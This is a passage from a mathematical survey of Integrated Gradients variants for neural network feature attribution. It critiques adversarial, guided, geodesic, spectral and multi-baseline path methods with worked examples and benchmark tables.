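The main gain is that a feature no longer loses credit for matching a fixed baseline. In the example, $x_2$ is 0 and would get no credit from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0). The attack changes $x_2$, so it can receive credit. Pan and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of an elephant in shadow. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline hardly marks the elephant's dark body, but Adversarial Gradient Integration does mark it.

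The attributions from each curve can also be informative before the method adds them up. For a picture of a koala on a tree, the attributions against "toilet tissue" cover only the animal, while those against "polecat" also cover part of the trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk helps distinguish the two animals because koalas live in trees and polecats do not. This is a guess about one picture, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline doesn't allow such a comparison because it doesn't produce separate attributions against each alternative class.

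It is less clear that the method removes the choice of baseline. Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest altered input that the network assigns to the target class, but the algorithm instead stops at the first point on its route where the prediction has changed, and this point depends on the step size. If we shrink the steps in the worked example towards zero, the attacks end just past the points where two classes tie. The attributions become 0.22 and 0.14 against class 2, and 0.44 and −0.12 against class 3. The credit for $x_1$ against class 2 nearly halves, although the model and the input are the same. The user no longer picks a baseline image, but still picks a step size, a step limit and a number of classes, which determine the baselines.

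In a model with only two classes, $\nabla p_c = -\nabla p_t$, so each step adds

$$-\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}\, d_i = \varepsilon \left|\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

to the attribution of feature $i$. The method then simply adds up absolute gradients, much like a stack of saliency maps taken along the attack. No attribution can be negative, even for a feature that counts against the predicted class. The attack raises such a feature, and the positive number means that the class benefits from the feature not being higher.

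### The steepest path and the learned features

Pan and colleagues also argue that their curve is better than a straight line in pixel space. A network's last layer usually computes each class score as a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(x)$ of learned features $\phi(x)$. The gradient of the score with respect to these features is $w$ everywhere, so steepest ascent in feature space follows a straight line, the shortest path between its ends. Backpropagation then converts this direction into changes in pixel values, and the resulting path in pixel space is generally curved.

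The translation does not preserve the straight line. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the learned features with respect to the inputs. Backpropagation gives the input direction $J^{\mathsf T} w$, and a small step in that direction moves the learned features along $J J^{\mathsf T} w$, which is generally not parallel to $w$. For example, if $\phi(x) = (x_1, 3x_2)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the input gradient is $(1, 3)$, and following it moves the learned features along $(1, 9)$ instead of $(1, 1)$.

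The algorithm also departs from steepest ascent by keeping only the signs of the slopes. In the worked example, the slope of $p_3$ is seven times as large in $x_1$ as in $x_2$. A steepest-ascent step of length 0.5 would lower $x_1$ by 0.495 and $x_2$ by 0.067, while the signed step lowers both by 0.5. Signed steps raise the target class's probability fastest for a given limit on how far any single feature may move. This is sensible for an attack, but it has no connection with shortest paths among learned features.

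The remaining support for the curve comes from experiments. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with a straight line between the same endpoints, the heatmap became sparser, with bright pixels scattered instead of concentrated on the object. They take this as a sign that the straight path is inappropriate. The change does show that the attributions depend on the path, as they must when features interact. But nobody knows which pixels the network used, so the fuller heatmap could be the less accurate one. The heatmaps also hide any differences among the lowest 80% of attributions by raising them all to the same value.

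### Whether the curves add up to Integrated Gradients

Pan and colleagues propose that the sum over all false classes is equivalent to Integrated Gradients, up to sign. They present this as an assumption inspired by the gradient identity, and it does not follow from the identity.

The identity relates gradients at a single point. If we integrated the gradient of every false class along one shared path, the identity would hold at each point, and the sum would equal minus the path attribution of the true class. Adversarial Gradient Integration instead integrates the gradient of the *true* class along a different curve for each false class. The curves separate after the input, so their terms cannot be combined point by point. In the worked example the sum is (1.05, 0.09), while Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives (0.45, 0), and the two are not proportional. With very small steps the sum is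 (0.66, 0.02), which is closer to proportional to the Integrated Gradients result but still different.

The totals differ as well. With $k$ false classes whose attacks end at $x'_1, \dots, x'_k$, completeness for each curve gives

$$\sum_i a_i = k\, p_t(x) - \sum_{c=1}^{k} p_t(x'_c)$$

With 20 classes and a confident prediction, the total attribution for Adversarial Gradient Integration can approach 20, while the total for Integrated Gradients cannot exceed 1 when the output is a probability. Dividing by $k$ makes the method more natural to interpret, as an average of path attributions over $k$ baselines, each with its own curve.

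Pan and colleagues argue that their method satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness because it integrates along paths. This is right for very small steps, and a feature that never affects the true class also gets zero. But the path depends on the model, so linearity over models fails. Symmetry can fail too, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about adaptive paths in general. In the three-class example, $p_3$ is symmetric in $x_1$ and $x_2$. At (−1, −1), where the network predicts class 3, the first step of an attack towards class 1 attributes 0.084 to $x_1$ and −0.084 to $x_2$. The attack towards class 2 does the reverse, so adding the two restores symmetry, but a random sample of target classes may include only one of them.

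### Twenty curves in a large space

Like a single line, twenty curves have zero volume, but they leave the input in several directions, whereas a line from a black image reaches it from only one. Their first steps all use the same gradient of the true class and differ only in the signs applied to it. After that, each curve moves in directions that raise the probability of its target class. The curves are therefore informative about how an attacker could change the prediction, but they are a poor sample of how the output responds to small changes in general, because the attack deliberately selects unusual directions.

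### Guided paths and counterfactual paths

Other methods let the model shape a single curve. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, keep a fixed baseline and try to avoid the large gradients that point away from the direction of travel. Ideally, they would choose the path with the smallest total

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\right| d\alpha$$

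which would require knowing the network's output everywhere. Their method takes a greedy shortcut. At each step it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest slopes and moves only those towards their final values.

A small model shows how this shifts credit. Let $f = x_1 x_2 + x_1$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The slopes at the start are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first, and its slope stays at 0 as it moves. Then $x_1$ moves with slope 2. The guided path attributes 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while the straight line attributes 1.5 and 0.5. A feature with a small slope moves while it has little effect, so the credit for its interaction with another feature goes to the other feature.

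The same model shows that linearity over models fails. If we add a second model, $2x_2$, which on its own gives $x_2$ an attribution of 2, linearity would require (2, 2) for the combined model. But the slopes at the start are now 1 and 2, so $x_1$ moves first, and the result is (1, 3). Kapishnikov and colleagues show that completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry hold. They leave additivity for further study, but this example shows that it fails.

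They also devised a test that doesn't require knowing which pixels matter. They followed closed loops from an image through two random points and back, and argued that every feature's attribution around a loop should be zero. On three networks, the mean squared error of Integrated Gradients was about four to five times that of the guided version. However, a method that ignores the model's gradients and splits every change in output equally among all pixels would have zero error, so a low error is weak evidence that a method divides the change well.

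A path that strays too far from the straight line can also make attributions worse. On retina scans, attributions from the guided path matched human annotations much less well than those from the straight line, until Kapishnikov and colleagues forced the path to pass through 20 points on that line. As more of these anchor points are added, the method approaches Integrated Gradients.

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the model to determine the baseline as well as the path. It takes a reference image from another class and alters the input by gradient descent until its learned features resemble those of the reference. The trajectory serves as the path and its endpoint as the baseline. Zhuo and Ge call this the first path method in which both depend on the model, although Adversarial Gradient Integration already had this property. The user still has to supply the reference image, and different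 references give different attributions.

This method satisfies completeness and dummy. For implementation invariance and symmetry, Zhuo and Ge extend the definitions to the layer that provides the learned features. Two networks with identical outputs but different features in that layer can therefore receive different attributions, which the original definition of implementation invariance forbids. Using the output layer instead would avoid the problem.

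### Geodesic paths and the no-cancellation axiom

A geodesic is a shortest path under some measure of length. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, measure length by how much the output moves:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla f(\gamma(\alpha)) \cdot \gamma'(\alpha)\big|\, d\alpha$$

Their motivation was a network trained to separate two crescent-shaped clusters. Its output was almost constant within each cluster, but Integrated Gradients gave some points a large positive attribution for one feature and a large negative one for the other. They proposed an axiom against this, *no-cancellation completeness*, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute change in output:

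$$\sum_i |a_i| = |f(x) - f(x')|$$

They state a theorem that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is the geodesic. The theorem is false in both directions. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the slopes are constant, so every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by 1, so no path, including the geodesic, satisfies the axiom. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, a path that runs along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and then back to (1, 1) gives attributions of 1 and 1. These satisfy the axiom, but the path's length is 6 and the shortest possible length is 2.

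The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, but such a path generally misses a fixed endpoint. For $x_1 - x_2$, the path leaves the baseline in the direction (1, −1) and never reaches (2, 1). In Adversarial Gradient Integration, the attack determines the endpoint, so the path can follow the gradient and no cancellation occurs in a two-class model.

The length also does not determine a unique path. It measures the total rise and fall of the output, so every path along which the output never reverses direction has the minimum length. If the output rises steadily along the straight line, Integrated Gradients already uses a geodesic. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but they are not unique in sloping regions either, because moving along a contour of the output adds no length.

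For images, the method optimises a path to stay near the straight line while avoiding large gradients, instead of computing geodesics. This takes about 14 minutes per image, 840 times as long as Integrated Gradients. The theorem does not support this procedure, so only experiments can show whether it helps. The axiom is also questionable, because a model can contain genuine evidence against a class, and an attribution method should be able to report it.

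### Spectral paths and entropy-regularised weights

Kim and colleagues derive the path from the image instead of the model. Their spectral path starts from a fixed baseline. For each colour channel, singular value decomposition splits the matrix of differences between the image and the baseline into simple patterns ordered by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, so broad structure appears before fine detail. An overlap setting controls how much the patterns fade in together, and at its maximum the path becomes the straight line from the baseline to the image.

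The model does not influence this path, so linearity over models survives. Kim and colleagues prove that the attributions turn with the image under quarter-turns and reflections if the model is indifferent to them, but this is weaker than symmetry between any two features. Consider a 2 × 2 image with a black baseline:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{whose largest pattern is}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1.17 & 0.72 \\ 0.72 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

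If the patterns enter one after the other, the two pixels in the top row start and end with equal values but differ along the path. They can therefore get different attributions even if the model treats them alike. The black pixel rises to 0.45 and returns to 0, so it can get a positive or negative attribution despite the black baseline. For example, if the output is the product of the top-left pixel and the black bottom-right pixel, the top-left pixel gets +0.22 and the black pixel gets −0.22, although the output is 0 at both ends of the path. The negative attribution violates non-decreasing positivity, because increasing either pixel never lowers the output.

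The order of the patterns is optimal in that it gives the closest possible approximation of the image at each level of complexity. Kim and colleagues stress that this does not establish whether the attributions are faithful to the model. In their pilot study on text, the method came close to Integrated Gradients only with a large overlap.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* keeps the straight line and changes how each step's credit is divided. If $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$ at step $k$, and $\Delta f_k$ is the change in output over that step, then

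$$a_i = \sum_k \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\; \Delta f_k$$

The weights at each step sum to 1, so completeness holds. But an exponential is never zero, so a feature that the model ignores still receives a share of the attribution, which violates the dummy axiom. For $f = x_1$ with an unused second feature and the recommended setting $\tau = 3$, a rise of 1 in the output gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.58 and the unused feature 0.42.

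The method's main claimed advantage is stability. Its theorem bounds the instability caused by changing weights, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$. As $\tau$ grows, however, the weights approach equality, and a map that gives every pixel the same value is perfectly stable but uninformative. A variant tested in the appendix multiplies each weight by the sign of the slope. Ignored features again receive zero, but the weights no longer sum to 1, so completeness fails instead.

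| Method | Baseline | What shapes the result | Axioms given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | Endpoint of each attack | Signed ascent towards a false class | Linearity over models, affine scale invariance, and symmetry unless the false classes are symmetric too |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | Fixed | Pixels with the smallest slopes move first | Linearity over models, affine scale invariance |
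| IG² | End of a descent towards a reference | Learned features of the reference | Linearity over models, affine scale invariance, and implementation invariance in its original form |
| Geodesic paths | Fixed | Movement of the output along the path | Linearity over models, and its own no-cancellation axiom |
| Spectral paths | Fixed | Patterns in the image, largest first | Symmetry, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance |
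| Entropy-regularised weights | Fixed | Squared slopes on the straight line | Dummy, linearity over models, affine scale invariance |

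## Averaging over many baselines and paths

A path that depends on the model gives up linearity over models, while a fixed path leaves open why anyone should prefer it to the alternatives. Another option is to use many paths and average the results. Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, argue for this from the structure of ReLU networks. Inside linear piece $j$, the slope with respect to feature $i$ has a constant value $w_i^{(j)}$, so a path attribution is

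$$a_i = \sum_j w_i^{(j)}\, \ell_i^{(j)}$$

where $\ell_i^{(j)}$ is how far feature $i$ travels while the path is inside piece $j$. One path crosses only a few of the many pieces, and a different path picks up different weights. Averaging over paths brings in more of the pieces. Averaging over baselines does so too, and it also reduces the influence of any single reference input. In both cases someone still has to decide how much each path or baseline should count.

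### Friedman's theorem

Cost-sharing theory explains why averages of paths are a natural place to look. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that additive cost-sharing methods can be written as sums of path methods. In the version that Lundstrom and colleagues restate, the cost $f$ is zero at the baseline, has continuous slopes and never falls when a demand rises, and no participant's share is negative. A method then satisfies completeness, dummy and additivity (the shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the separate shares) exactly when it has the form

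$$a_i(x, f) = \int a_i^{\gamma}(x, f)\; d\mu^x(\gamma)$$

Here $a_i^\gamma$ is the attribution along a monotone path $\gamma$ from the baseline to $x$, and $\mu^x$ is a probability distribution over such paths. With the extra axiom of non-decreasing positivity, the result extends to neural networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that the same distribution applies to ReLU networks wherever the attributions exist, provided almost no path runs along a border between linear pieces.

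The distribution $\mu^x$ may depend on the input but not on the function. This excludes Adversarial Gradient Integration and Guided Integrated Gradients, which choose a new path for each model. The theorem gives no reason to prefer any of the remaining methods. It permits distributions ranging from one that puts all its weight on the straight line to one that spreads its weight over thousands of curves.

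Choosing among them requires further axioms, and *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1999) considers three pairs. If shares must not depend on units of measurement, and a participant who demands more must never pay less, the only methods left are averages over the orders in which participants can be served. Replacing the second condition with average-cost pricing for interchangeable goods leads to the Aumann–Shapley method, which is Integrated Gradients. The third pair leads to serial cost sharing, in which all demands grow at the same speed and each stops when it reaches its final value.

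### One function, several averages

The proposal to include "all paths" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a weighting. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2\, x_2$$

from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slopes are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$. On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$, so Integrated Gradients gives

$$a_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac23, \qquad a_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac13$$

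The Shapley value, which the Shapley–Shubik method uses as its attribution, averages over the orders in which features can be switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this is also an average over $d!$ paths, one for each order, that run along the edges of the box between the baseline and the input. For $x_1x_2$, the feature that rises last gets all the attribution, so the average is (½, ½).

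Only one feature changes along an edge, so the path integral there is the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends. The Shapley value therefore depends only on the model's outputs at the corners of the box, no matter how many paths it averages over. For example, $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ agree at all four corners of the unit square, so they get the same Shapley values, even though their gradients differ everywhere inside the square.

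Weighting the same curves equally is still ambiguous. Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^k$, the attribution of $x_1$ is $2/(k+2)$. To average over all the curves with $k$ between ½ and 2, we could pick $k$ uniformly from this range. We could also describe the same curves as $x_1 = x_2^m$, with $m = 1/k$, and pick $m$ uniformly from the same range, which would weight the curves differently.

| Weighting of the paths | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
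|---|---|---|
| Straight line only | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Both orders equally | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Curves with $k$ uniform between ½ and 2 | 0.627 | 0.373 |
| The same curves with $1/k$ uniform between ½ and 2 | 0.695 | 0.305 |

Single monotone paths can give $x_1$ any share from 0 to 1, and so can averages of them. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one path, but it still depends on the chosen distribution over paths.

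### Random paths from broken sticks

Jeon and colleagues keep the baseline fixed and draw random monotone paths from a stick-breaking process. Take a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction, then a random fraction of what is left, and so on without end. Each piece gets a random time between 0 and 1, and at that time the feature jumps by that fraction of its total distance. In symbols, with every feature getting its own stick,

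$$\beta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1, c), \qquad \pi_k = \beta_k \prod_{j<k}(1-\beta_j), \qquad t_k \sim U(0,1)$$

$$F_i(t) = \sum_{k:\, t_k \le t} \pi_k, \qquad \gamma_i(t) = x_i' + F_i(t)\,(x_i - x_i')$$

The attribution is the average of the path integral over many such paths. When the concentration $c$ is large, the stick breaks into many small pieces, so every feature moves at nearly constant speed and the path approaches the straight line.

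The opposite limit is just as informative. As $c$ approaches 0, the first piece becomes almost the whole stick, so each feature makes its entire move at one random moment. The features then switch on one at a time in a random order, which gives the Shapley value. For $x_1^2x_2$ we can calculate everything in between. The mean of $F_1(t)$ is $t$ and its variance is $t(1-t)/(c+1)$, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are independent, so

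$$a_1 = \int_0^1 t\; d\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_1(t)^2\big] = 1 - \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[F_1(t)^2\big]\, dt = \frac23 - \frac{1}{6(c+1)}$$

This is ½ at $c = 0$ and 0.583 at $c = 1$, and it rises towards ⅔ as $c$ grows. Setting $c$ therefore means choosing between two established methods, although Jeon and colleagues treat it mainly as a way to control noise. In their example image, a high value gave a speckled map like that of Integrated Gradients, while a low value gave a cleaner object but a chequered background.

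They tested the method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using insertion and deletion scores. These are the areas under the curve of the model's confidence as pixels are added or removed in order of attribution. A good attribution map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

| Network | Insertion: straight line | Insertion: random paths | Deletion: straight line | Deletion: random paths |
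|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.096 | 0.443 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.243 | 0.704 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.158 | 0.515 | 0.038 | 0.018 |

They also removed the top 10% of pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained a network on what was left. Its accuracy was 31% when the pixels were ranked using random paths, compared with 40% for Integrated Gradients and 39% for the guided version, so the pixels removed using random paths were more useful for training.

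The gain in insertion is surprisingly large given that Jeon and colleagues report their best results with $c = 10$, where the average for $x_1^2x_2$ is 0.652, close to the straight line's value. By the variance formula, each pixel halfway along such a path deviates from the straight line by about 15% of its total change, independently of its neighbours. The method therefore averages gradients over noisy images around the line, and much of the improvement may come from this smoothing rather than from a fairer division of credit.

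Random paths also give a spread of attributions for each feature. Jeon and colleagues use this spread to make a second map, which shows the probability that a pixel's attribution exceeds a threshold, assuming attributions are normally distributed. Attributions differ between paths only when features interact, so a feature with a large average and a small spread contributes about the same amount whatever the values of the other features. The average can hide large differences between paths. In the earlier example with the term $10(x_1-x_2)^2$, both features average ½, but the two orders give very different splits.

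### What monotone paths cannot reach

On a monotone path, every feature stays between its baseline and input values. All monotone paths between the two points therefore lie inside one box, with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. The model's behaviour outside this box has no effect on the attributions, which Lundstrom and colleagues use in their proof of the repaired theorem. With a black baseline, the box contains only images in which no pixel is brighter than in the photograph.

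This limits what any average over monotone paths can reveal about the model's behaviour near $x$. A square covers a quarter of a small disc centred on one of its corners, and a cube covers an eighth of a small ball. In $d$ dimensions the share is $2^{-d}$, provided that every feature differs from its baseline value. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, all monotone paths together reach only a $2^{-150{,}528}$ share of the inputs close to $x$, however they are weighted. With a fixed baseline, pixels that match the baseline's colour also still receive zero attribution. Both problems call for baselines on other sides of the input.

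### Baselines from the training data

Expected Gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

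The formula combines the average over baselines and the average along each line into a single average. A computer can therefore estimate it by repeatedly drawing one baseline and one point on its line and taking the gradient there, without averaging along the whole line for any baseline.

Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions during training, penalising a network whose attributions look wrong. One random draw per training step was enough, since the errors average out over many steps and every training image serves as a baseline at some point. In one experiment, they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one under heavy noise, although its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. This shows that the attributions need little compute and are useful as a training signal,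 but not whether they explain a finished network well.

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmarks, which used synthetic data and kept or removed the top-ranked features in various ways. Expected Gradients won 17 of them, by small margins of 0.1% to 7%. They report a p-value of 0.00007 from a test that counts wins and treats the benchmarks as independent, but all 18 apply variations of one procedure to the same kind of data.

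A pixel now loses all credit only if it matches every baseline, so black pixels can receive credit. Completeness now means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues worked out the corresponding versions of the other axioms. Symmetry, for example, now gives two features equal credit if the model treats them alike, they have equal values in the input, and swapping them leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged. Photographs rarely meet the last condition, which is new, since a pixel near the top is more likely to show sky than one near the bottom. Two pixels that play the same role in the model can then receive different credit because of the photographs used as baselines.

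The choice of baseline distribution can reverse a ranking. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$. The baseline (1, 0) gives 0 and 1, because only $x_2$ has to change. If half the baselines are of each kind, the average is (⅓, ⅔), so $x_2$ looks twice as important as $x_1$ rather than half as important. The model's output is 0 at both baselines, so the total to be explained is the same. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* observes that averaging may only replace the problem of choosing a baseline with that of choosing a distribution.

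The same article describes a case where baselines drawn from the training data clearly worked. In an altered set of handwritten digits, the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. Expected Gradients highlighted that corner, and removing it confirmed that the network depended on it. A simple edge detector produced a map that looked more sensible to people but did not depend on the network at all.

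Expected Gradients does less well on the local question. Because $\alpha$ is uniform, the sampled points spread evenly along each line, and only 1% of them lie in the last hundredth of the distance to the input. Most of the others are blends of two unrelated photographs.

### Baselines with similar outputs

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, propose drawing the baselines from near the input. They illustrate their objection to Integrated Gradients with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the input (1.5, 1.5) gets attributions of 2.5 and 3.5, while (4, 4) gets 10 and 6. Yang and colleagues call these results misleading because both inputs lie where the function's slope in $x_1$ is three times its slope in $x_2$.

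They are misleading only as answers to the local question. At (1.5, 1.5), most of the rise from zero did take place in the region where $x_2$ matters more. The property that Yang and colleagues want, *weak dependence*, requires attributions to depend on the input only through the weights and bias of its linear piece. They argue that a baseline inside the same piece guarantees it. But on a single piece Integrated Gradients reduces to

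$$a_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i')$$

which still depends on how far each feature moves. From the baseline (1.4, 1.1), which lies in the same piece as (1.5, 1.5), the attributions are 0.3 and 0.4, so $x_2$ again comes out ahead. The ratio is 3 to 1 only when both features move by the same amount, as the argument tacitly assumes. Without the factor $x_i - x_i'$ the property would hold, but the result would then be the plain gradient.

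The method also does not look for baselines in the same piece, or even for images with similar pixels. It runs the training images through the network, sorts their raw class scores into a few clusters, and finds the cluster to which the input belongs. It then divides this cluster further and takes the image closest to each centre as a baseline, weighted by the size of its group. The attribution is

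$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D(x)}\left[(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha\right]$$

where $D(x)$ is the distribution over that cluster. Yang and colleagues used nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average cluster holds as many images as more than a hundred classes. The baselines are "near" the input in the sense that the network responds to them somewhat similarly, and a line between two such photographs crosses many linear pieces.

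The experiments are more favourable than the theory. Yang and colleagues used 50,000 validation images and roughly 20 gradients per image for each path method:

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
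| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.184 | 0.278 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

They measured the output as a fraction of its original value, so the scores are not comparable with those of Jeon and colleagues. Local Path Integration scores best among the path methods in every column, sometimes by very little, but the plain gradient has a much better deletion score on ResNet-34. Local Path Integration with 5 baselines also did better than Expected Gradients with 20 on their combined measure, insertion minus deletion. So the choice of baselines can matter more than their number, although these results do not show that the chosen baselines capture the model's behaviour around the input.

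### Baselines on one line

A larger number of baselines can even leave the method on the same line. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, start with an ordinary baseline $x'$ and draw further baselines from the line between it and the input:

$$b_s = x' + s\,(x - x'), \qquad s \sim p$$

The straight line from $b_s$ to $x$ is the last part of the original line, from $\alpha = s$ to $\alpha = 1$. Integrated Gradients with baseline $b_s$ is therefore the same integral as before with a later start:

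$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; b_s) = (x_i - x_i')\int_s^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Now average over $s$. The gradient at the point $\alpha$ enters whenever the baseline lies before that point, which happens with probability $G(\alpha)$, the cumulative distribution of $s$. Swapping the order of the two integrals gives

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha$$

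Averaging over infinitely many baselines is thus equivalent to integrating gradients along one line with unequal weights. If the baselines are uniformly distributed, the weight is $\alpha$, so gradients near the input count most. Conversely, any continuous weight that rises from 0 to 1 along the line corresponds to some distribution of baselines. Kamalov and colleagues present this as a computational advantage, because a single weighted sum replaces random sampling and takes no more computation than Integrated Gradients. For smooth models, the error of the weighted sum with $m$ gradients shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for random sampling.

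The reweighting brings back some of the saturation problem. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with input 2 and baseline 0, the slope is 1 only on the first half of the line, where the weights are smallest, so the attribution falls from 1 to ¼. This satisfies the new form of completeness, since the output at the input is 1 and the average output along the line is ¾, but the attribution no longer accounts for most of the rise from the original baseline.

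Kamalov and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance from gradient noise to a third, if the noise at different points on the line is independent. They confirmed this factor on three functions of three variables. But the weights also shrink the attribution. If the slope is constant, as in their linear test function, the attribution halves and its square falls to a quarter, so the noise variance relative to the squared attribution rises by a third. Multiplying every Integrated Gradients score by 0.58 would reduce the variance just as much without changing the scores' relative sizes.

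### Baselines in every direction

If the baselines form a smooth set of $m$ dimensions, the straight lines from them to $x$ fill at most $m + 1$ dimensions. A finite set of baselines, such as a collection of photographs, gives only finitely many lines. Baselines along a curve give at most a surface, and baselines on a line through $x$ give only that line. For the lines to fill a region of the full $d$-dimensional input space, the baselines must form a set of at least $d - 1$ dimensions.

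A sphere around the input has exactly $d - 1$ dimensions. Suppose that the baselines are uniform on a sphere of radius $R$ centred on $x$, and that $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1, as in Expected Gradients. A sampled point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ lies at distance

$$r = (1 - \alpha)R$$

from the input, so $r$ is uniform between 0 and $R$, and the direction is uniform too. The probability of landing in the thin shell between $r$ and $r + dr$ is $dr/R$. The volume of that shell is $S_d\, r^{d-1}\, dr$, where $S_d$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1. Dividing the probability by the volume gives the density:

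$$\rho(r) = \frac{1}{R\, S_d\, r^{d-1}}$$

The density is $1/(2\pi R r)$ in the plane and $1/(4\pi R r^2)$ in three dimensions. It is positive everywhere in the ball, so changing the model in any small region of the ball can affect the attributions, which is not true with a finite number of paths.

The density falls as $r^{-(d-1)}$, so the points concentrate around the input. Half of them lie within $R/2$ of it, whereas with uniform sampling of the ball the share would be a quarter in two dimensions, an eighth in three, and effectively zero for an image.

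Baselines made by adding Gaussian noise to the input lie very nearly on a sphere around it. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes a Gaussian centred on the input as a common choice of baseline distribution. If the noise in each of 150,528 features has standard deviation $\sigma$, the baseline's distance from the input is about $388\sigma$ and typically varies by only 0.2%.

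Substituting the density into the formula for Expected Gradients turns the average over lines into an integral over a volume:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{S_d}\int_{|y - x| < R} \frac{x_i - y_i}{|y - x|^{d}}\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}(y)\; dy$$

The factor $x_i - y_i$ has opposite signs for baselines on opposite sides of the input. For a linear model, whose slopes are the same everywhere, the two sides cancel and every attribution is zero, however steep the model is. Baselines in every direction cover the neighbourhood, but the average attribution depends on how the gradient changes across it, not on the slope at the input.

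## Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood

The factor $x_i - y_i$ makes the slopes of a linear model cancel out. Dropping it leaves the average gradient over the region, which for a linear model is the slope itself. SmoothGrad estimates an average of this kind.

The reason to use a region is that a slight change to an image can go in any direction and always has some size. The gradient at $x$ covers every direction, but in a deep network it may be accurate only over a tiny distance. Slopes along a path cover a longer distance, but only in one direction. Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if a partial derivative changes sharply between images that look the same, its value at one image is less meaningful than its local average. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) more cautiously suggests that local averages may show meaningful directions more clearly than gradients at single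 points.

### SmoothGrad and the blurred model

SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise to every feature of each copy, and averages the gradients:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommended about 50 copies and a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They chose these settings largely by looking at the maps, since there was no ground truth to compare them with.

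Now define a blurred model, whose output at $x$ is the average output over all noisy copies of $x$:

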